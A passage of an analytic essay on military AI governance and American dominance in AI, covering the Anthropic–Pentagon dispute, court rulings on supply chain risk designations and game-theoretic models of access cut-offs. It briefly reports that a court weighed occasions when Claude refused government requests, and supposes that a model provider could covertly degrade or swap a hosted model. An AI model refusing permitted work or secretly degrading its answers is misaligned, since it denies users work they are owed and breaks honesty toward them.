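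States negotiate over autonomous weapons in separate, older talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 Guterres urged states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning weapons that work without human control. On 21 November 2026 the convention's 128 members agreed instead to work towards an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 states had wanted a binding treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked a treaty.

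### Anthropic's terms of use and the Pentagon

Any army that buys an AI model is bound by the uses the company's contract forbids. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February to agree. When it did not, he declared that no military contractor could do business with the company, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). OpenAI stepped in within hours, Gupta writes. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

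The Pentagon had a reasonable case, because Congress and the courts already decide what the American military may lawfully do, and a commander needs to know that a model won't refuse in the middle of an operation. Foreign governments similarly objected that Anthropic, a private company, was making decisions about Mythos that belonged to states, but unlike the Pentagon, they could not blacklist the company.

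Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, took Anthropic's side in court. They argued that no company can keep a promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They added that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before issuing the formal determination.

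Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The courts reached opposite results, mainly because they read one law, but not the other, as applying only to suppliers with a bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
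|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Is a bad motive required? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic: the designation was invalid and punished the company for its public statements | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Latest step found | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November |

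The second designation still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it unless Anthropic wins the case.

The two sides also seem to describe the terms differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog's account of a CNBC interview, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That would be a much wider restriction than the two limits in most accounts of the dispute, though Michael is not a neutral source. The same account cites CNBC reporting that American forces used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had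 collapsed, which suggests that a military cannot always immediately stop using a model it has built into its work.

### What the dispute means for allied forces

The appeals court's reasoning should matter more to allied forces than who won. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the company's model for government agencies, after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also took into account occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

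By that test, an American model is a greater risk to Japan's armed forces than to America's, because the supplier trains it outside Japan, can update it, and must also obey the American government. Gupta adds that Anthropic could at least turn to an American court, while a foreign military customer has no equivalent protection. She slightly overstates this, since a defence ministry can negotiate penalties into its contract, although a penalty paid months later does not help a unit that needs the model now.

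The limits that Anthropic defended also protect other countries less than they might hope. As Axios describes it, the surveillance limit protects Americans, so it would not stop American agencies from using Claude to watch people in Germany or Kenya. The limit on autonomous weapons is broader, but it binds only Anthropic's customers. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks. A state that wants humans to keep control of weapons therefore cannot rely on one supplier's terms.

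States depended on foreign weapons makers long before AI, and not only on American ones. France withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer of the Rafale fighters it sold to India, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons to them. An aircraft keeps working as delivered, but Gupta warns that the provider of a remotely hosted model could slow its answers, make them less accurate or substitute an older version, and the customer might not be able to prove it. She does not claim that this has happened. A ministry could reduce the risk by running the model on its own secure servers.

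### The withheld satellite images of Iran

During the Iran war, the American company Planet Labs said it would comply with a White House request to withhold its images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely. It would release some images case by case, such as to meet urgent needs, according to a Bloomberg report that Gupta quotes. Foreign governments and journalists who relied on these images lost a way to follow the war and check American claims about it.

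As with the June order, an American company cut off foreign users because of a decision in Washington. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, the company resisted its government. A supplier can also act on its own. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink service there, and Ukraine could not make him change his mind.

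A missing satellite image is in some ways easier to deal with than a missing AI model. The customer knows at once that the image is missing, and another country's satellite may be able to photograph the same place. A model may be built into the software that sorts intelligence or plans supplies, so replacing it can mean testing the whole system again. But missing images are harder to prepare for, because an army can keep a copy of an open-weight model for emergencies but can't store images of troop movements that haven't happened yet.

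### Rules without the main military powers

The A Coruña text places no obligation on the United States or China, and even its signatories can ignore it without penalty. It could still affect suppliers through government purchasing. If the 45 signatories required defined uses, test results and audit trails in their contracts, a company that wanted to sell to Britain, Germany and Japan would have to provide them. This need not cause a dispute with Washington, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for limiting American forces, and a British contract with stricter terms would not restrict those forces. Compliance would be hard to check, since most military contracts are secret.

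Supporters of such texts also argue that a norm can form before powerful states accept it. The treaty banning nuclear weapons shows that a majority of states can create a legal rule without the powerful ones, but not that the powerful ones will follow it. States without nuclear weapons negotiated the treaty at a UN conference that could decide by vote, so the nuclear powers could not block it. The conference adopted it in 2017, and it entered into force in 2021, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined, and none has dismantled a warhead because of it.

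Regulating military AI looks more promising than the nuclear treaty in one respect. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts and voted for the first UN resolution, so a later administration could return to positions the country held as recently as 2024. But many of the states that want rules for military AI are buying it, whereas most members of the nuclear treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up. Compliance would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can count warheads but would struggle to tell whether a drone's software waits for a human decision before it fires.

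The nearly 100 states that wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the example of the nuclear ban treaty and negotiate one in another forum, by majority vote. They would then have to give up weapons that enemies outside the treaty could keep. Ukraine endorsed the voluntary text at A Coruña, but it would have good reason to refuse a binding ban that Russia had not joined.

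## How far the comparison with hegemonic power holds

The talks on military AI resemble eight other attempts by states without a frontier developer to influence the standard-setter or protect themselves from it. In the table, "leverage" means something these states could offer or withhold.

| Case | Leverage held | Response chosen | Result obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Important banks, networks and software | Asked Anthropic and Washington for access | Places for organisations in about 15 countries, on Anthropic's terms |
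| June order | Customers, and a summit with President Trump | Protested and proposed exemptions for trusted partners | Access to Fable 5 restored, on terms settled between Anthropic and Washington |
| Britain | Skilled testers | Tested models early and lobbied Washington | Early access to many models, but not to Mythos 5.1 |
| EU and Australia | Markets of 450 million and 27 million people | Set conditions for market entry | Reports and answers from developers in the EU, no bill yet in Australia |
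| Standards bodies | One vote per country | Drafted and voted on standards | No standard yet for a frontier model's dangerous abilities |
| UN, New Delhi and China's AI organisation | Large numbers | Held talks and signed voluntary texts | No known change in a developer's conduct |
| Pax Silica | Chips, minerals, ports and money | Joined the American group | Chips for the United Arab Emirates, no promise of models |
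| Alternatives | Money, engineers and data centres | Built national models or used open-weight ones | A fallback some months behind the frontier |
| Military AI | Votes and defence contracts | Agreed on principles and sought a treaty | No binding limits |

States did best when they had something the other side wanted. Emirati money helped to buy chips, and useful test results helped Britain get models early. Votes in large forums achieved much less. Leverage rarely carried over from one subject to another. The EU could demand answers from OpenAI about its agents, but could not use the same powers to get a bank access to Mythos.

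Some of these cases overlap because the June order affected several of them. They can still reveal errors in a theory of hegemony, but there are too few of them to confirm one.

### Does the leader supply a public good?

*Hegemonic stability theory* quotes the economist Charles Kindleberger's argument that the world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". He treated economic stability as a public good, which benefits a country whether or not it contributes. Small and medium-sized countries are tempted to rely on others to provide it, so together they provide too little. A dominant country, or hegemon, has enough power and enough at stake to provide it alone.

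*Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* describes how scholars applied hegemonic stability theory to currencies. They credited British dominance for the gold standard and American dominance for the Bretton Woods system, which lasted until 1971. They blamed the instability between the world wars on the lack of a dominant country.

For AI, the theory predicts that the leader will pay for safety and others will contribute little. Project Glasswing partly fits this prediction, since hospitals that paid nothing towards it still benefit from repairs to Windows and Linux. But access to a restricted model is not a public good, because the developer can withhold it.

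Scholars of trade had a similar dispute. Gowa writes in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that critics challenged the assumption that free trade is a public good, one from which no country can be excluded, and concluded that a stable world economy does not need a hegemon. She thinks they overstated their case. Whether countries can be excluded matters for AI because a leader that can withhold access can demand money or obedience in return.

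Smaller countries have also contributed more than the theory suggests. Britain gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI models, and ten other countries have set up testing institutes. The software and institutes cost far less than stabilising the world's currencies, which may be why smaller countries have been willing to pay for them.

Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner accepted Kindleberger's argument but put more weight on how economic ties affect a state's own power. Their version better explains the White House's policy of securing American systems before partners receive a new model.

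Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, studied regimes, the shared rules and institutions in a policy area, to understand order in world politics. In a later book, he wrote that a theory of hegemony must also explain why weaker states defer to the leader. Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, quote that passage and draw on his work to list a hegemon's resources, including military strength, control over raw materials, markets and capital, and an advantage in highly valued goods.

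By that list, American power in AI is great but incomplete. American companies have the best models and the most capital, but China refines most of the rare earths used in magnets, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Emirati bargain fits the expectation that states supplying something the United States lacks will get the best terms, but the Dutch experience fits it less well, because the Netherlands had to lobby in Washington against new limits on ASML's sales.

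### Acceptance and obedience

Hegemony over norms exists only where governments think the leader's rules are right and would not drop them as soon as they could. Ikenberry and Kupchan use the word socialisation for the process by which foreign leaders come to hold such beliefs. They describe three routes:

| Route | What happens | Historical example | Closest parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Beliefs change, then policy | President Wilson's peace programme after the First World War | The spread of company safety frameworks |
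| External inducement | Threats or rewards change policy, then beliefs | Britain and France after the Second World War | Pax Silica and access to restricted models |
| Internal reconstruction | The hegemon rebuilds a country's institutions, and beliefs follow | Germany and Japan under American occupation | None |

In their view, persuasion is rarely enough by itself. Crowds cheered Wilson in France and Britain in December 1918, but both governments had just won a war and felt little need for new ideas. Wilson also had no economic or military aid to offer with his programme. The allies accepted the League of Nations but insisted on harsher terms for Germany than he wanted.

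Inducement can change beliefs because a politician who has given in to a foreign power would rather defend the policy on principle than look weak. People also tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done, and officials may absorb a leading power's ideas by working in its institutions. Israel's phrase for its membership of Pax Silica, "Collaborative Sovereignty", could be such a defence on principle, though Israeli officials may have believed in the idea already. The Dutch trade minister simply said that membership would strengthen his country's trading position.

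According to Ikenberry and Kupchan, socialisation requires a leader that offers clear principles and a political crisis that makes foreign elites receptive to them. Neither condition was clearly present in 2026. The White House did not publish its framework for reviewing models, and its science adviser rejected global governance of AI. Mythos alarmed foreign governments, but it did not threaten their hold on power.

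Their theory therefore predicts that states will comply with the standards more than they believe in them, and most of the cases fit this prediction. For example, German and Indian officials asked for Mythos, but they did not argue that Washington should decide who received it.

Published safety frameworks and pre-release testing are exceptions. American companies were among those that spread both practices, and the EU, Britain and Australia now promote them without American pressure.

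A leader can also provoke disputes by departing from principles it once promoted. Ikenberry and Kupchan cite American interventions in the Third World during the 1960s and 1970s, after the United States had spent decades urging Europeans to respect self-determination. In a milder example from military AI, the United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts but not the third.

It is hard to tell acceptance from obedience while the leader is strong, because a government may sign the same text out of fear or conviction. Beliefs are easier to observe once the leader's material power has declined. If other countries kept using American tests after American models had lost their lead, that would be better evidence of hegemony over norms than anything that happened in 2026.

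*Gramsci, hegemony, and international relations* (Cox, 1983) takes its idea of hegemony from the Italian Communist leader Antonio Gramsci. Cox later wrote that "universal norms, institutions, and mechanisms" sustain a hegemonic order by guiding private groups as well as states. On this view, the dominant power's rules work best when they seem to apply to everyone and other policies no longer seem legitimate.

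Anthropic's early safety policy was universal in this sense, since Claude gave the same refusal to a virologist in Boston as to one in Jakarta. The June order treated people differently by nationality. Cox's theory therefore fits the spread of safety frameworks between 2023 and 2025 better than it fits the American controls of 2026, which did not depend on foreign consent.

### A game about standards

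Governments that agree on the need for a shared standard may still want different ones. Krasner (1991) examined such disputes over radio and telecommunications in *Global Communications and National Power*. All the states involved would have been worse off without shared institutions, but each of the many possible agreements suited some states better than others. The outcome depended mainly on the states' relative bargaining power. According to the academic blog Crooked Timber (2024), the political scientist Jack Knight made a similar point about social rules in general, arguing that power matters more to how they emerge than most economists think.

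A simple game illustrates the argument. A leader and a follower each choose between two standards for testing AI models. Both gain if they choose the same one, but A suits the leader better and B suits the follower better:

| | Follower chooses A | Follower chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses A** | Leader 4, follower 2 | Nothing for either |
| **Leader chooses B** | Nothing for either | Leader 2, follower 4 |

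Once both sides use A, the follower would lose by switching alone, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. For the same reason, neither side would abandon B on its own once both use it. Either standard could therefore last, and the side that can commit first gets the one it prefers. A country whose companies already test their models by standard A has in effect committed to it.

The follower could refuse to give way and hope for B, but this is risky. If neither side can predict the other's choice, the game has an equilibrium in which the leader chooses A two-thirds of the time and the follower chooses it one-third of the time. They then match less than half the time:

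(2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9

Each side can expect an average of only 1.33, so the follower does better by accepting A and taking its 2.

Krasner found that states created shared regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the disputes alone. They created none for radio broadcasting or remote sensing, which includes satellite photography. In those two areas, power was unequal and states disagreed on basic principles. A weak state can disrupt a strong one's radio signals by transmitting on the same frequency, but refusing to sign an agreement does not stop a satellite from taking photographs.

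Access to frontier models is more like satellite photography. If Indonesia refused to accept American testing standards, Claude would work just as well in the United States. The game therefore exaggerates the follower's bargaining power by assuming that the leader gets nothing without an agreement. Suppose the leader's domestic customers alone are worth 3. Agreement on A would then add only 1, and the leader would never agree to B, which is worth only 2 to it. This helps explain why states in the nine cases did best when their refusal would have hurt the other side.

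### The risk of losing access

The game so far assumes that the follower can keep what it has accepted. Suppose instead that the leader might revoke access with probability *c*. The follower would then be left at −2, because it has built its systems around a model it can no longer use. It also has an outside option worth 1, such as an open-weight model. Its expected payoff from adopting A is:

2(1 − *c*) − 2*c* = 2 − 4*c*

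The follower adopts the American model (A) only if 2 − 4*c* is greater than 1, so the risk, *c*, must be below 0.25. A government that puts the risk higher than that should choose the open-weight model, even though the American one is worth twice as much while it remains available.

The limit depends on how good the outside option is and how well the follower has prepared:

| Change to the example | The follower adopts A if *c* is below |
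|---|---|
| No change | 0.25 |
| The outside option improves from 1 to 1.5 | 0.125 |
| The outside option falls from 1 to 0 | 0.5 |
| Preparation raises the payoff after a cut-off from −2 to 0 | 0.5 |
| The follower can switch at once and still get 1 | 1 |

A better open-weight model gives a country more reason to turn down the American standard, but a country that can switch to it immediately also risks little by using the American model first. The United States might therefore gain more followers if its allies had good alternatives to fall back on, even Chinese ones.

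This calculation also helps explain why Russia and Cuba joined China's organisation, since they had little American access to lose. Japan and Britain presumably expect more reliable access.

No government can estimate *c* accurately from a single 18-day cut-off. In 2025 Leicht described American factions that disagree about how to win the AI race. People who expect AI to decide wars want to keep the best models from foreigners, while those who see it as a source of economic power want to sell as much as possible. If these factions are still competing, the risk could change with each decision.

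The leader also loses if followers see too high a risk that it will cut them off, so it may gain by limiting its own freedom to do so. Anthropic wants officials to block models only under a law with a transparent and fair process, and such a law would also reassure foreign customers.

### Control of a chokepoint

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how a state acquires the power to cut others off. Companies build networks to save money or gain customers, and new users tend to join where most others already are, so traffic ends up passing through a few hubs, such as the financial messaging system Swift. A government with authority over a hub can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also gather information about them, which they call the panopticon effect.

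Besides authority over the hub, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could use Swift both to collect information and to shut other countries out, as long as they agreed. The United States could also collect information from the internet, but it had no legal means to make its companies shut other countries out.

This theory fits the June order well. The Commerce Department had jurisdiction over Anthropic and could invoke an export law, though no court tested whether that law allowed the order.

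The settlement that followed also resembles the panopticon effect. Anthropic promised the American government early access to important models and quick reports on serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse. American officials could therefore learn about a danger to another country before that country's government does.

The need for suitable institutions may also explain why governments have gained less from other chokepoints. The Economist advises the Netherlands and South Korea to prize their strengths in chipmaking machines and memory chips. Neither government is known to have threatened to withhold these products in return for access to models. Such a threat would be credible only if the government had the legal power to stop the sales and was willing to provoke Washington.

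Farrell and Newman expect threatened states to look for ways around the hubs. They agree with the political scientist Daniel Drezner that the United States would probably lose its position only if allies defected, because allies are best able to build alternatives. So far the evidence is mixed. South Korea plans its own frontier project, but it also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. The two are compatible because an alternative takes years to build. States stay in a network as long as they gain more than they lose from it, and the follower in the game decides the same way.

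The theory also fits AI models less well because customers can switch models independently. Banks need Swift because other banks use it, so no bank can easily leave alone, whereas a bank in Mumbai can replace Claude without asking any other bank to do the same. The Mumbai bank's position is closer to ordinary dependence on a supplier with few good substitutes, which Farrell and Newman distinguish from network power.

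### Is AI different?

AI companies can enforce a rule without any government's acceptance by training a model to refuse certain requests, whereas hegemony over norms depends on acceptance. But older technologies also imposed rules through their design. People join Facebook because their friends use it, whether or not they like its approach to privacy, and banks use Swift for similar reasons. In Ikenberry and Kupchan's second route, too, acceptance can come after obedience. The lack of formal consent is therefore not new, but a model's refusal is more intrusive because it can depend on exactly what the user asks.

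Access to the dollar can be revoked through sanctions, just as access to frontier AI can be revoked, so revocability is not a clear difference between the two. In May 2018 President Trump announced that he was restoring sanctions on Iran, many of which applied to foreign companies, including some with no presence in the United States. Bruno Le Maire, then France's finance minister, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

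The June order was unusual mainly because foreigners had no way to avoid it. A French company could avoid the Iran sanctions by ending its business with Iran, but a French hospital could have done nothing to keep Fable 5. European governments also have some influence over Swift, which is based in Belgium, but no comparable authority over Anthropic.

A frontier model's users also depend on two actors that may disagree, the company and its government. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the company withdraws a model and, independently, a 20 per cent chance that the government cuts off access. The combined risk is:

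1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28

Each risk alone is below the limit of 0.25 in the game, but together they exceed it.

Such disagreements existed before AI. Farrell and Newman describe how the American government tapped the internal data of American internet companies without the companies' knowledge or consent. Disagreement can also help foreign users. The Economist suggests that a country can gain influence just by becoming a large customer, since AI companies will then lobby against American restrictions that hurt their foreign buyers. Anthropic did negotiate to restore access in June, but only after obeying the order within hours. Having two actors involved may therefore make a cut-off more likely but shorter.

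Some of the American rules for AI are unpublished, and others change within weeks. Secrecy also occurs outside AI. Farrell and Newman report that in 2019 many of the legal interpretations behind American surveillance were still unknown. A government can obey a rule it has never seen if someone tells it what to do, but it will struggle to defend that rule to its voters as right. This is a good reason to doubt that the United States has hegemony over AI norms, but not to doubt that it has power. The doubt applies less to the general practice of testing before release, which has changed much less than the detailed rules.

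Open-weight models give states a way out of dependence, but the usual reply is that older forms of dependence had one too. Oil buyers can choose among many sellers. According to Farrell and Newman, the American decision to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers appears to have made China's government rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. But building a chip industry takes years, while a ministry with suitable computers can start using a downloaded model almost at once. This difference may not last. Leicht warns that if misuse becomes harmful enough, even China might have to publish fewer models close to the frontier.

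States that refuse the leader's standard can still be harmed by the leader's models. An OpenAI agent could break into a government website in a country that buys nothing from OpenAI. This too has precedents, because a country outside a currency system can still suffer when the world economy collapses. Kindleberger's theory starts from the fact that no country can fully protect itself from instability.

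These harms do change the follower's calculation. Suppose that AI attacks cost every country 1, and that access to a restricted model halves this cost by helping defenders. The follower's payoff is then 1.5 while it has access, −3 after a cut-off and zero with its outside option. Its expected payoff from adopting A is:

1.5(1 − *c*) − 3*c* = 1.5 − 4.5*c*

This is above zero if *c* is below 0.33, compared with the earlier limit of 0.25. The follower now accepts a greater risk of a cut-off because it needs the leader's model for defence. The leader's bargaining position therefore improves as AI attacks become more harmful, even if its own companies' models contribute to them.

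### Would others follow an American system?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told The Economist that he wanted an American AI regulator with both public and private elements, modelled on the agency that regulates brokers and stock markets. He thinks that if America moves alone, the rest of the world will sign up to its system. The magazine thinks he may be right about safety rules, but it expects America and China to restrict models for economic and strategic reasons as well.

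Hassabis is probably right if signing up only means buying models that have passed American tests. Companies would test each model once and sell it in many countries. Other governments would not have to do anything, and many would have no testers who could offer a second opinion.

Other governments would be less likely to accept American results in place of their own rules. The EU would have to give up legal powers it began to use in August 2026, and Britain would have to trust American testers instead of AISI. Chinese leaders would have little reason to let an American regulator judge their companies' models. Constantin reported that the American-led coalition Hassabis helped propose at the G7 summit in June won no binding commitments.

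Governments would be more likely to regard the American system as legitimate if they had some influence over it. In the game, the leader could offer a revised standard that pays it 3.5 instead of 4 and pays the follower 2.5 instead of 2. The follower's expected payoff would be:

2.5(1 − *c*) − 2*c* = 2.5 − 4.5*c*

This is greater than 1 if *c* is below 0.33, so some states that would reject the original standard would accept it with the concession. In practice, an American regulator could publish its thresholds for comment and invite foreign testers to take part. Google would benefit if this spared it from meeting different rules in each country, so Hassabis has a commercial reason to hope for a single system.

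A new regulator could not by itself promise reliable access to models, because the Commerce Department would still have its export powers. Congress could limit those powers or require notice before a cut-off. Without such a law, a foreign bank that used only models approved by the regulator could still lose them overnight.
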